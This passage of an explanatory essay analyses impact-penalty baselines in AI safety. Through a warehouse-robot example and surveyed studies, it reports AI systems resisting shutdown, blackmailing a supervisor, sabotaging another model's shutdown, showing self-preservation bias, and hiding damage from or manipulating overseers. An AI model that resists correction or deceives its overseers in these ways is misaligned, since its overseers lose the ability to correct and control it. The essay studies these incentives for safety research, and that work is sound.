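An AI that never came on would still get the 10 from the other's cooperation, so cooperating is now worth $10 - 10 = 0$ and refusing is worth $1 - 0 = 1$. The AI therefore has a reason to pursue only what its own activation adds. But if the same subtraction were applied to an AI that people would restart, it would also cancel the value of doing the task, because the restarted AI would get about as much as the original. Armstrong and Levinstein did not work out how to adapt the subtraction to this case.

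### A redesigned AI and the regress

Turner pointed out that people might also respond to an idle AI by trying another design. He observed that when people imagine an AI doing nothing, they usually picture everyone forgetting about AI, which is unlikely.

A redesigned AI that resembles the original has its own inaction baseline. To predict what would happen if it did nothing, the original has to predict what the redesigned version would do, which depends on what that version expects the next one to do, and so on. Turner asked where this would end, and guessed that people would probably switch to a completely different kind of agent.

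An invented example shows how much depends on that last agent. Suppose a robot that clears the aisle earns a reward of 50, but incurs a penalty of 100 if the aisle would otherwise have stayed full. Each version of the robot acts only if the reward exceeds the penalty, and people replace every idle version with the next.

If people would give up after version 10, that version compares a clear aisle with a full one. Acting would leave it with $50 - 100 = -50$, so it stays idle. Version 9 can predict this, so its baseline is also a full aisle and it stays idle too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier version. But suppose people would replace version 10 with a machine that has no impact penalty and would clear the aisle at once. Version 10 then compares a clear aisle with a clear aisle, incurs no penalty and acts. Version 9 expects version 10 to act, so it acts too, as does every earlier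 version.

Version 1 has the same design in both cases. Its caution depends on its guess about a machine that people would build only after ten failures. If the chain never ends, both patterns are self-consistent, since all versions may act or all may stay idle, each expecting the next to do the same.

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* considered a question-answering AI that keeps events on the course they would have taken if nobody had built it. People would seem to fail mysteriously at building such AIs, the commenter wrote, and would then build a friendly one. If that later AI would transform the world, the baseline includes the transformation, and an AI that caused a similar one today would count as having a low impact.

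Turner thought that the stepwise baseline escapes the regress, since nobody redesigns a robot because it paused for a minute.

### Backups and the size of the penalty

Sometimes the replacement is already standing by. Suppose two AIs share a task, and either would take over the whole of it if the other did nothing. Each calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each has a penalty near zero, even if the two together have an enormous effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described this backup problem and credited Armstrong with noticing it first. (An AI might also build the backup itself.)

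Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a different risk with several AIs, that many small impacts may add up to a large one. Each AI then contributes little, unlike the case of backups, where either AI would have produced the full effect alone. To address accumulating impacts, they propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output, which they describe as a patch for one particular issue.

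How far a possible replacement lowers the penalty depends on how likely it is and on what it would do. The calculations that follow are derivations from the definition of the penalty, not published results. Suppose the AI makes a change of size $D$, and that if it had done nothing, a replacement would have made exactly the same change with probability $q$. With probability $1-q$, nobody would have done anything. The AI then matches the baseline with probability $q$ and departs from it by $D$ otherwise:

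$$\mathbb{E}[\text{penalty}] = q \cdot 0 + (1-q)\,D = (1-q)\,D$$

With $D = 100$ and $q = 0.95$, the expected penalty is 5. In Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the possible replacement lowers $R$ from 1 to 0.05, because the change is certain if the AI runs and 95% likely if it doesn't. In both cases, the prospect of a replacement has the same effect as dividing the weight on the penalty by 20.

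A replacement may also do something different. If its result would lie at a distance $E$ from the AI's result, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{penalty}] = (1-q)\,D + q\,E$$

In the warehouse, suppose that clearing the aisle is a change of 60 and breaking a lamp is a change of 40. Suppose also that the deviation measure adds up changes and treats gains and losses alike. As before, $q = 0.95$. In the last row of the table, the supervisor would respond to an idle robot by giving up on the aisle and building shelves over the boxes, which is a change of 90.

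| What a replacement would do | Penalty if the robot clears the aisle carefully | Penalty if it clears the aisle and breaks a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the designer stipulates that nobody steps in | 60 | 100 |
| Clear the aisle carefully | 3 | 43 |
| Clear the aisle and break a lamp | 41 | 5 |
| Build shelves over the boxes | 145.5 | 185.5 |

With a careful replacement, the robot receives almost no penalty for the task itself but still receives 40 for breaking the lamp. The robot does better by breaking the lamp if the replacement is clumsy. A deviation measure that counted only losses would remove that perverse result, but the clumsy robot's penalty would still be only 5.

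In the last row, completing the task departs from the baseline. A robot that clears the aisle as asked has an expected penalty of 145.5, more than twice what it would be if nobody stepped in. If the robot built the shelves instead, the penalty would be $0.05 \times 90 = 4.5$. So a realistic baseline gives an AI a reason to copy whatever its replacement would have done.

Armstrong and Levinstein found the same incentive when they considered choosing the replacement themselves. In their set-up the AI sends a message, and a coherent message would normally show that the AI had turned on. They therefore put a stand-in, perhaps a person or a chatbot, inside the box to write the message if the AI stays off. This gives the AI a reason to imitate the stand-in perfectly and do nothing more.

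They avoid this by comparing only worlds in which the task succeeds. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, a random selector picks one if the AI is off, and the designers later announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. A random pick succeeds one time in a thousand. The AI's penalty compares the world in which its advice succeeded with the world in which a random pick succeeded. The penalty therefore excludes the success itself but still includes any other effect the AI had on the world.

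Another way to deal with backups is to have each AI assume that the other is off. Armstrong and Levinstein use this assumption to get a large effect out of two cautious AIs, Alice and Bob. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs an $x$-coordinate and a $y$-coordinate to deflect it. Alice supplies $x$ and cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so her output has a low impact. Bob supplies $y$ under the same assumption about Alice, and together they deflect the asteroid.

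The scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other, since each would then have to explain away the other's presence. *high impact from low impact continued* describes a worse flaw. Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else, possibly dangerous, if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only the worlds in which Bob is off, but Bob is actually on. The post's tentative remedy is to check whether a superintelligent observer could tell from Alice's output that it depended on Bob's status. A baseline in which nobody retries is less exposed to this flaw, because the false assumption affects only the world used for comparison, and the AI still has to predict the real consequences of its actions.

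### Preemption and the definition of harm

Philosophers use the term "preemption" for cases in which one event causes an outcome that another event would have caused anyway. Such cases are a standard problem for the counterfactual comparative account of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone near two camps. One camp holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone can't tell which camp is which, and it bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so the comparative account implies that the drone did them no harm. Beckers and colleagues think it clearly did. An impact penalty with a realistic baseline has the same defect. The rebels' attack is a replacement with $q = 1$, so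 the penalty is zero.

Their definition avoids the result in two steps. First, its test for causation allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. The rebels did not in fact kill anyone. If that stays fixed and the drone does not fire, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Second, under the definition, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below a default level of well-being that suits the context.

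The same approach works in the warehouse. Nobody brought in a second robot while the first was clearing the aisle. If the designer keeps this fact and removes the robot's work, the result is the baseline in which the designer stipulates that nobody steps in, so that baseline has a principled justification as well as a practical one. The designer can't hold repairs fixed in the same way, because the baseline contains no damage to repair.

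People can still disagree about which default to use. Beckers and colleagues describe a medical system that misses an operable tumour which a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have led to. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that it makes explicit that the two sides disagree about the default.

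Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the comparative account, but they also measure harm against a default action or policy that somebody chooses, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice. For an action $a$ with outcome $y$ and a default action $\bar{a}$, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y'} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y' \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},y') - U(a,y)\}$$

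Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced for the same person, and $U$ is that person's utility. The formula counts only cases where the default would have been better.

One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

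A realistic default would reverse that ranking. To extend the example, suppose that if this doctor did nothing, a colleague would give treatment 2 with probability 0.95, with the same result for each patient. The expected harm of treatment 2, which kills some patients, then falls to $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. If the two treatments succeed or fail independently, 16% of patients would die after treatment 1 but would have recovered with treatment 2. The expected harm of treatment 1 is therefore $0.95 \times 0.16 = 0.152$, about thirty times that of treatment 2.

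The two groups disagree about how to handle preemption. Beckers and colleagues object that the formula from Richens and colleagues lacks a sophisticated definition of causation. For complicated cases, Richens and colleagues offer a version that depends on the causal path that produced the effect. They reply that the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and can be computed only in simple models with few variables. Their own formula works with continuous doses. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective one and only 2% less benefit. Both groups still let people choose the default instead of basing it on a prediction of what would have happened.

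### Realistic and stipulated baselines

A realistic baseline has advantages when the replacement is careful. The robot isn't penalized for clearing an aisle that somebody would have cleared by noon anyway, so its penalty is mainly for the broken lamp. It also has less reason to offset its work by putting the boxes back after collecting its reward. Doing so would lower its penalty if the designer had stipulated that nobody else would ever have cleared the aisle, but it takes the aisle further from a baseline in which a second robot would have cleared it.

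These advantages depend on who the replacement is, and the most likely replacement for an AI is a similar AI with similar faults. The discount $1-q$ then lowers the penalty for the damage as much as the penalty for the task, and lowers both further as AIs become more common. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong treated a similar effect as helpful. Early runs of a cautious AI might change society simply by succeeding, but once such AIs were in general use, one more run would make little difference. He suggested that committing to a million experiments might reduce the social impact of each. But if a million AIs are ready to take the same action, the penalty on each for taking it is near zero, however harmful the action is.

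Telling an AI to assume that nobody steps in can distort its baseline, because the AI may treat the assumption as evidence about everything else. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* describes a juror whom the judge has told to assume that the accused took no part in a brawl, although a journalist has just said in court that he did. If the juror keeps all the evidence and adds the assumption, the most likely explanation is a conspiracy, which would also make the accused look innocent of the murder he is on trial for. The judge didn't intend that. In the warehouse, suppose that only a fire alarm would keep the supervisor from replacing an idle robot. An AI that treats "nobody replaced me" as evidence will infer a fire alarm, so its baseline will be an evacuated building and it will count every packer still at work as a deviation.

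The designer therefore has to remove the replacement from the model directly, without changing the AI's other beliefs. The post suggests that the juror could instead imagine the nearest world where the awkward evidence never came up, even if that world is impossible. It adds that the right counterfactual depends on why someone is asking for it.

A realistic forecast of the replacement works for deciding whether to deploy the robot, but the stipulated baseline is safer for a penalty that has to restrain the robot once it is running. Its main drawback is excessive caution, which the supervisor will notice because the boxes are still in the aisle. An AI that overestimates $q$ is not cautious enough. If the true chance of a replacement is 0.5 and the AI puts it at 0.95, a change of 100 gets a penalty of 5 instead of 50, and nobody can check the estimate by watching the robot work.

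Lowering the penalty's weight until the overcautious robot starts to work is risky. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times with no result and find that the next reduction produces dangerous behaviour. Comparing only worlds in which the task succeeds, as with the thousand stocks, removes the penalty for the cleared aisle without weakening the penalty for the lamp.

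## Anticipated shutdown and the incentive to avoid it

An impact penalty restrains a running robot better if its baseline leaves out the replacement that people would otherwise send for. But the baseline should include shutdown for the penalty to restrain the robot better, and this is the strongest argument for including any human corrections at all.

Suppose the supervisor will switch the warehouse robot off at 11:00 whatever it does, and the robot could prevent this by jamming its off-switch. The deviation measure is attainable utility, with a single auxiliary goal that pays 1 for every minute the robot is on. With a discount factor of 0.996, a robot that will stay on indefinitely can expect $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ from this goal, and a robot that is off can expect nothing. The size of the departure at 11:00 depends on what the designer put into the baseline:

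| What the robot does | Baseline includes the shutdown | Baseline robot stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the supervisor switch it off | 0 | 250 |
| Jams the switch | 250 | 0 |

The robot expects the same shutdown in both cases. Escaping is a large departure from a baseline that includes the shutdown, while accepting shutdown is a large departure from a baseline in which the robot stays on.

Turner made this argument in the comments on Vika's post about baselines. Another commenter had suggested comparing each possible next state with the current state, so that in the red light example killing the pedestrian would count as a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give an AI a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The commenter was puzzled, since letting people switch the AI off seemed to be the lowest-impact option. Turner replied that the AI is running when the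 comparison is made and could keep running, so accepting shutdown would greatly reduce what it can attain.

The starting-state baseline has the same fault, because the robot was on at the start. Comparing with the current state instead avoids penalizing the robot for old changes, but the robot is still on in every current state until it is shut down.

### The Correction experiment

Turner and colleagues built a small grid world, Correction, to test whether a penalized agent would leave its off-switch alone. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and it disables the switch by touching it. If it doesn't disable the switch within two time steps, the episode ends. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown.

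The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, but it must disable the switch to get there. Disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 2 that the agent never observes. An agent that disables the switch and finishes the task therefore scores −1, so the best result is to accept shutdown, fail the task and score 0.

The attainable utility agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. They used a discount factor of 0.996 and a penalty weight of 0.67. Five of the seven agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. Only two of the seven left the switch alone.

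| Agent | Baseline | Changes in ability that count | Point of comparison | Left the switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attainable utility agent | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Ninth step | Yes |
| Inaction version | Inaction | Gains and losses | Ninth step | Yes |
| Starting-state version | Starting state | Gains and losses | Ninth step | No |
| Decrease-only version | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Ninth step | No |
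| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Ninth step | No |
| Model-free version | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Next step | No |
| Standard learner | None | None | None | No |

The starting-state version differs from the full agent only in its baseline, and that difference was enough to make it disable the switch. Turner and colleagues attribute this to delayed effects, as they do for the model-free version. That explanation fits poorly here, because the starting-state version planned as far ahead as the two agents that passed. A better explanation, suggested by Turner's later comment about the current-state baseline, is that the agent is on in the starting state, so disabling the switch keeps its abilities close to the baseline. Both versions left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1, at which point reaching the goal was no longer worth the penalty.

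### Gains in ability and looking ahead

Including the shutdown in the baseline isn't enough by itself to stop an agent from avoiding it. The decrease-only agent and the relative reachability agent both had such a baseline, and both disabled the switch. An agent that has escaped shutdown can do more than one that is off, so a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for disabling the switch.

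Turner and colleagues penalize an AI for becoming more able to pursue other goals, even though one of those goals might be the right one, because the designers also have to be able to correct the AI to pursue it. Their example is a robot that avoids correction by hiding in the factory. Penalizing losses of ability as well gives the robot a reason not to switch itself off when nobody else was going to. They expected relative reachability to pass all five of their test worlds if it also penalized gains and used the stepwise baseline, but they did not run that version.

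The model-free agent had the right baseline and counted gains, but it compared the two options only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain the failure with the same staying-on goal as above. At the first step, the Q-values for disabling the switch and for doing nothing are

$$Q(s_1, \text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250, \qquad Q(s_1, \varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 249$$

Both values assume the best possible choices afterwards, and for a goal of staying on, the best choice after a no-op is to disable the switch at the next step. The agent is therefore comparing disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later, and the difference is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown gives 250. (Strictly, the agent is also on while it waits, so the second total should be 250 as well. The one-step penalty would then be zero, which makes the failure worse.)

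In the experiment's settings, after scaling by the no-op total of 249 and the weight of 0.67, the one-step comparison penalizes the agent by about 0.003 for disabling the switch, while the comparison with shutdown penalizes it by 0.67. Reaching the goal is worth 0.33 after its own penalty. Ignoring the short delay, an agent with the one-step comparison therefore gains about 0.33 by disabling the switch and finishing the task. With the other comparison it loses about 0.34, so it does better by staying put. In this one-goal example, a weight below roughly 0.5 would make disabling the switch worthwhile even with the right baseline and a long enough view.

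The planning agents used inaction rollouts to avoid the problem. They compared abilities at the ninth step, by which time the agent was running in one rollout and off in the other.

### Distant, uncertain and provoked shutdowns

In Correction, the shutdown was certain and two steps away, and only disabling the switch could affect it. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollouts covered the relevant events, but a real robot may not know how far ahead those events are.

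Suppose the warehouse robot uses nine-minute rollouts and considers jamming its switch at 10:20. The rollouts with and without the jamming both end around 10:29, long before the supervisor arrives. The robot is on in both, and in either case it could still jam the switch later, so the penalty is close to zero. At 10:55 the same act would count as a departure of 250, so the robot has a reason to jam the switch early. By 11:00 the stepwise baseline already includes the jammed switch. The inaction baseline does better because in it the robot is still switched off at 11:00, and every later minute of running counts as a departure.

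Shutdown may also be uncertain. Let $p$ be the probability that the supervisor switches the robot off if the robot leaves the switch alone. The robot's expected ability is then $(1-p) \times 250$, versus 250 if it jams the switch, so jamming is a departure of $250p$. That is 237.5 when $p = 0.95$ and 0.25 when $p = 0.001$.

The smaller penalty doesn't necessarily change the robot's choice. If shutdown has probability $p$ and would make the robot lose a task reward $G$, jamming the switch gains it $pG$ on average. The penalty is also proportional to $p$, so $p$ doesn't affect which is larger. But it does matter when the robot has another reason to disable the switch. If the switch sits on a post in the shortest path to the boxes, knocking the post down saves the same amount of time however small $p$ is, and at $p = 0.001$ the penalty is almost zero. The penalty therefore protects the switch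 least when people need it for an emergency that nobody foresaw. An AI that underestimates the chance of shutdown always has this problem.

The two baselines that passed Correction give different results when the AI itself provokes the shutdown. Suppose the robot breaks a lamp at 10:20 and the supervisor will switch the robot off at eleven because of the glass, though she would have left it on if it had stayed idle. In the inaction baseline, the robot never moved, so the lamp is whole and the robot is still on after eleven. Accepting shutdown is a departure of 250 from that baseline, and jamming the switch brings the robot's abilities back to it. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing at 10:55 leads to shutdown, whatever caused it, so jamming the switch is the departure.

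Correction could not show this difference, because its shutdown was due whether or not the agent had done anything. To discourage resistance, a baseline has to include the shutdown that people will carry out given what the AI has already done, rather than the shutdown of an AI that had always been idle, or no shutdown at all.

Larger experiments with attainable utility did not address the question. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow, spread and die by simple rules. Its worlds have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and damage to green patterns counts as a side effect. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the attainable utility agent earned 111% of the reward an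 ordinary learner did, with 39% of the side effects.

That is good evidence that the method can reduce collateral damage in a messy environment. But the four tasks involve no off-switch, and the researchers did not assume or model a second agent who might intervene. They also compared each action with a no-op only one step ahead, as the model-free agent in Correction did. Turner (2022) presents both sets of experiments in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* but states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Turner also proves that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

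### Shutdown tests on language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models try to avoid shutdown. These tests are evidence about whether a system that expects people to stop it will act on that expectation, but none gave a model an impact penalty or a baseline.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive of these experiments, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the models received a message that running the command again would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

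The researchers then told the models in advance to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that much follows about catastrophic cases, because the evidence comes from a single harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Thorstad also cites a follow-up in which DeepMind's interpretability team told three models that the way to let the shutdown happen was to keep requesting the next problem. Resistance disappeared, even when the team wrote in the prompt that a more capable system would replace the model.

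The follow-up is good evidence against a fixed drive to survive in those models. It is weaker evidence against the incentive relevant to an impact penalty, because that incentive doesn't require such a drive. The warehouse robot has a reason to jam its switch because it can't clear the aisle when it is off. In the original test, the models had a task but weren't clearly told whether shutdown took priority, and several put the task first. Clear instructions almost eliminated this behavior, but they work only for a system that follows instructions, and only for the kinds of correction that somebody thought to mention.

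Thorstad also recounts a test in which Claude 4, an AI model from Anthropic, had access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed each model benchmark scores for a deployed system and a candidate replacement that was up to five percentage points better on average. The model judged each case twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the deployed system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

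Over 1,000 scenarios, the rates for 23 models ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, and 13 models exceeded 40%. The rate did not simply follow general ability. More reasoning before the answer usually lowered it. For example, turning off reasoning in the small model Qwen3-8B raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. Biased models often cited switching costs that were not in the prompt when they were in the deployed role, but dismissed the same costs in the candidate role.

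A model that argues for whichever side it is given would also score highly, so the rate may partly measure advocacy. Either way, the result matters for baselines that rely on an AI's own forecasts, because a model that overstates the downsides of being replaced may also underestimate how likely people are to replace it. Its baseline would include too few corrections.

Some models also protect other models from shutdown. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a paper from researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, includes a scenario in which a model grades another AI agent's work, and company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold. The other agent's work is below the threshold, so an honest grade would lead to its shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in one experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history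 of good interactions with.

The same report describes a dispute over what causes such behaviour. A Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Song, a researcher on the other study, said its prompts contained no such language. According to a second Fortune article, the researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. A forecast that an AI supervisor will switch off a failing robot may be too optimistic.

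None of these choices reveals a motive by itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, and notes that choosing KEEP resembles self-preservation but doesn't show that the model has survival as an objective.

### Override as a cost to the AI

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, treats the possibility of human override as a cost that applies to almost any goal. Let $X^*$ be how much of its goal an AI could expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss when that happens. The AI can then expect to achieve

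$$X^* - d, \qquad d = vL$$

An AI can have an incentive to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, as long as pursuing the goal takes time and requires the AI to keep running. But the AI also has to regard its goal and its own competence as settled, so that it sees no value in being corrected by an override. An AI that expects its supervisor to catch its mistakes may do better with her present, in which case $d$ can be negative.

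A positive $d$ doesn't yet mean that resistance pays. The AI could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them. Leaving aside some costs specific to particular responses, Clark values each alternative to compliance as

$$R = q\Delta - c - p\,(d' - d)$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the response works, $\Delta$ is the part of $d$ it would recover, and $c$ is the value lost by carrying it out. With probability $p$, people notice and react, which raises the expected loss to $d'$. Compliance has a value of zero.

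Take an AI with $X^* = 100$, a 20% chance of override, and a loss of 100 if it happens, so that $d = 20$. It could try to halve the chance of override, which would recover 10. The attempt costs 2 and works half the time, and if people notice, they are certain to override. With a 10% chance of that, $R = 5 - 2 - 8 = -5$, and the AI complies. With a 2% chance, $R = 5 - 2 - 1.6 = 1.4$, and the attempt pays. (The numbers are invented. Clark declines to give values for most of these quantities, because nobody can currently measure them.)

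Clark argues that a benevolent goal gives less protection than people might hope. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't gain by destroying humanity, but it may gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. Clark stipulates that there are roughly 20,000 of these people out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. Even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare, total welfare, with everyone counted equally, would fall by only that fraction. The argument fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if losing control over the AI makes the whole population worse off.

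Thorstad disputes a similar step in earlier arguments. Thorstad argues that an AI that cares about human preferences need not be indifferent between stopping when asked and carrying on. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would turn out badly. Clark rules out this second reason by assuming that the AI regards its goal as settled and so would not learn from the request. The disagreement is therefore largely about what future AIs will be like, and Clark concedes that people disagree about how common settled goals are.

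Clark's formula does not include an impact penalty, but one can be added. Suppose each auxiliary goal is also worth 100 to the AI if nobody overrides it and 0 if somebody does. If the AI complies, its expected ability is 80. If it tries to reduce the chance of an override, with a 2% risk that people notice, its expected ability is $80 + 5 - 1.6 = 83.4$.

If the baseline includes the chance of override, complying matches it and the attempt departs from it by 3.4. A penalty weight of 0.5 then lowers the value of the attempt from 1.4 to −0.3, so the AI complies. If the baseline instead assumes that nobody will ever override the AI, the baseline ability is 100. Complying then departs from the baseline by 20 and the attempt by only 16.6, so the same penalty weight raises the value of the attempt from 1.4 to 3.1. A heavier weight would raise it further.

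## How people respond to what the AI does: manipulation, restraint and repair

Overriding an AI is only one way people respond to what it does. If the warehouse robot clears the aisle, the packers may move their bench into it. If the robot breaks a lamp, the supervisor may replace the lamp, or close the aisle and search for other damage. The designer has to decide whether these reactions count towards the robot's penalty. They actually happen, unlike the retries and replacements that would follow if the AI stayed idle.

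### Turner's three cases

In 2018 Turner tried to work out which effects an AI should be held responsible for when it shares an environment with a person. He called an AI clingy if its penalty leads it to prevent other people's effects as well as limit its own. In his set-up, an AI $M$ and a human $H$ each choose an action every turn and see the other's past actions. Either can always do nothing, and the AI predicts both the human and the world perfectly. Let $E(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the set of all effects, immediate and delayed, that follow when the human uses policy $\pi_H$ and the AI uses policy $\pi_M$.

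In the one-off case there is a single turn. The AI stands at a panel where one button razes a city for a gain of 0.001 and the other does nothing. Turner penalizes whatever happens if the AI acts but not if it does nothing:

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus E(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

The human has no time to react, so the whole difference is the AI's doing.

The stationary case has many turns, but no action changes which actions are available later or what they do. Suppose the human sees the AI press a button and decides to press one of her own. The one-off formula would charge the AI for her button too. Turner therefore has her behave, in the comparison world, as though she had watched the AI carry out its plan, while the AI in fact does nothing. Writing $\pi_{H|M}$ for that behaviour, the AI answers for

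$$E(\pi_{H|M}, \pi_M) \setminus E(\pi_{H|M}, \varnothing)$$

Her button press now appears in both worlds, so it cancels out. Copying her behavior from one world into the other does no harm here, because the buttons work the same way whatever anyone pressed earlier.

The iterative case drops that restriction. The AI pushes a vase to the left, where the human can reach it, and she decides to break it. In the comparison world the vase never moved, so she can't break it even if she acts as though it had moved. The AI would therefore be held responsible for her decision.

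In Turner's solution, the AI compares carrying out the plan through each step with stopping one step earlier. An effect counts if it follows from the longer version but not the shorter one, and still happens when the AI completes the whole plan. Because of the second condition, a broken vase doesn't count against an AI that pushes the vase off a table and catches it, since the vase would break only if the AI stopped halfway.

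Turner concluded that this method counts the AI's own effects against it but not the human's. Whether it does seems to depend on how far ahead the simulations run. If each comparison covers a single step, the push is already in both simulations by the time the human breaks the vase, so the breakage cancels out. Krakovna objected that the AI's own delayed effects would then cancel out too, such as the breakage of a vase that the AI puts on a conveyor belt. Turner replied that both simulations run indefinitely. But then the push leads to a broken vase in only one simulation, and the human's decision counts against the AI after all. A time limit can't separate the two cases, because a vase can break three steps after the AI acts whether a belt or a person breaks it.

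### Restraint and manipulation

Even a perfect separation would leave the designer with a dilemma. If the penalty counts human reactions, the AI can lower it by keeping people from reacting. If it doesn't, the AI can get people to do whatever it would be penalized for doing itself. Turner noted that an AI that can influence a person only through what she perceives could threaten her with something terrible, and that an AI that can act on her directly could use cruder methods. A designer who leaves human reactions out of the penalty is in effect assuming that nobody can corrupt the humans.

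Yudkowsky gave an extreme example of restraint, in which an AI with an inaction baseline edits its programmers to do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and then done nothing. In the warehouse, an edited supervisor would walk past the clear aisle at eleven and still send for a second robot to clear it. A milder example is an AI that paints cars pink and then obscures people's vision so they don't notice the color.

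These examples also suggest that a designer would not want to penalize every reaction. After an AI cures cancer, people notice that they are well, hospitals lose income and the population grows. All of these depart from the baseline, but the first is the purpose of the cure. Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers approve a short list of such consequences in advance. He noted that the AI would then have a reason to influence the list, or to steer the programmers towards lower-impact tasks.

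Krakovna doubted that penalizing an AI for people's reactions would lead it to immobilize them, because immobilizing people is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead give the AI a reason to avoid undue influence over them. Naiff and Goel reason similarly that an AI that suspects a person of planning a crime should leave them alone rather than restrain them, because the benefit of restraint is debatable and its impact is high.

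That reply works against crude restraint, but not against concealment. Suppose the robot breaks a lamp, which is a change of 40. If the supervisor finds the glass, she will close the aisle and rearrange it, which is a further change of 70. The robot has an inaction baseline and a deviation measure that adds up changes. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the robot does next | Broken lamp | Supervisor's reaction | Restraint | Total |
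|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on working | 40 | 70 | 0 | 110 |
| Locks the supervisor in her office | 40 | 0 | 200 | 240 |
| Sweeps the glass under a shelf | 40 | 0 | 2 | 42 |

Locking the supervisor up is the worst option, as Krakovna expected, but hiding the glass is the best. The programmers' case also depends on what the designer measures. If the deviation measure covers only the programmers' behavior, a perfect edit produces no deviation, because they behave exactly as they do in the baseline. A measure that included the state of their brains would show a very large deviation.

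Turner listed concealment among the ways an AI could game his attainable utility penalty. As a safeguard, he proposed a penalty large enough to rule out any action that doesn't make the AI's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Sweeping up glass doesn't help clear an aisle, so it would normally be ruled out. But if the supervisor would switch the robot off on seeing the glass, hiding it lets the robot keep running and finish the job. The safeguard then allows the sweeping, and only a penalty for avoiding shutdown discourages it.

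### Before and after the AI acts

Krakovna thought the real conflict might be between avoiding offsetting and avoiding manipulation. The simple form of the stepwise baseline stops counting an effect that arrives later through a person, while the inaction baseline keeps counting it but encourages offsetting. She wondered whether some combination of the two would avoid both problems.

Vika's later argument that some offsetting is desirable, and that the task reward can protect the effects people want, makes this conflict less sharp. If that is right, allowing offsetting is a smaller drawback of the inaction baseline, and the baseline's resistance to manipulation counts for more.

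The other is the inaction rollout. Suppose the robot persuades a packer to throw out a lamp that is in its way. The lamp is thrown out in a rollout from the moment of persuasion but stays in a rollout from a no-op, so the robot incurs the penalty even though it was the packer who threw the lamp out.

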